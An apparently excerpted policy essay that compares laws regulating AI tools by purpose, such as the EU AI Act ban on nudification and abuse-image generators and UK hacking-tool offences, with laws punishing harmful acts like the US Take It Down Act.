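Some laws regulate tools according to their purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The ban mainly targets image, video and audio generators, so it does little about a language model that writes abusive text.

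The ban covers systems made for this purpose and, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, systems that foreseeably produce such material if the provider hasn't taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a business or person using a system breaks the ban only by using it specifically to make such material. Before the ban took effect, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source providers who take reasonable precautions shouldn't be liable when others misuse their systems. The final wording seems to leave room for that defence, but a regulator will have to decide whether a safeguard is adequate when anyone with the weights can remove it.

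Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 could plausibly apply to a modified model advertised for hacking. The Act makes it an offence to supply a program or electronic data intending that someone will use it to break into computers, or believing that someone is likely to. China's criminal law similarly punishes people who supply tools made specifically for breaking into computer systems.

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would also make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI image generator designed to produce child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Making such images is already illegal, so even a developer testing its own safeguards could break the law. In November 2025, the government proposed letting authorised organisations carry out these tests.

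Laws against criminal tools let the police act before anyone is hurt, and they do not affect a novelist whose model has no criminal purpose. They work best on tools with one obvious use. A general-purpose language model has thousands of uses, so a prosecutor would often have to rely on the publisher's advertising to prove a criminal purpose, and careful publishers will reveal less in their advertisements.

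Other laws punish the harmful act, whatever tool the person used. Fraud and unauthorised access to computers were crimes long before language models existed. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

These laws put no burden on people who do no harm, so Hartford's comparison with knives and cars is most convincing here. The AI Act's duties for deployers, the people who use AI systems, also don't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. But police have to find the offender, who may be in a country that won't cooperate, and punishment comes too late for the worst harms.
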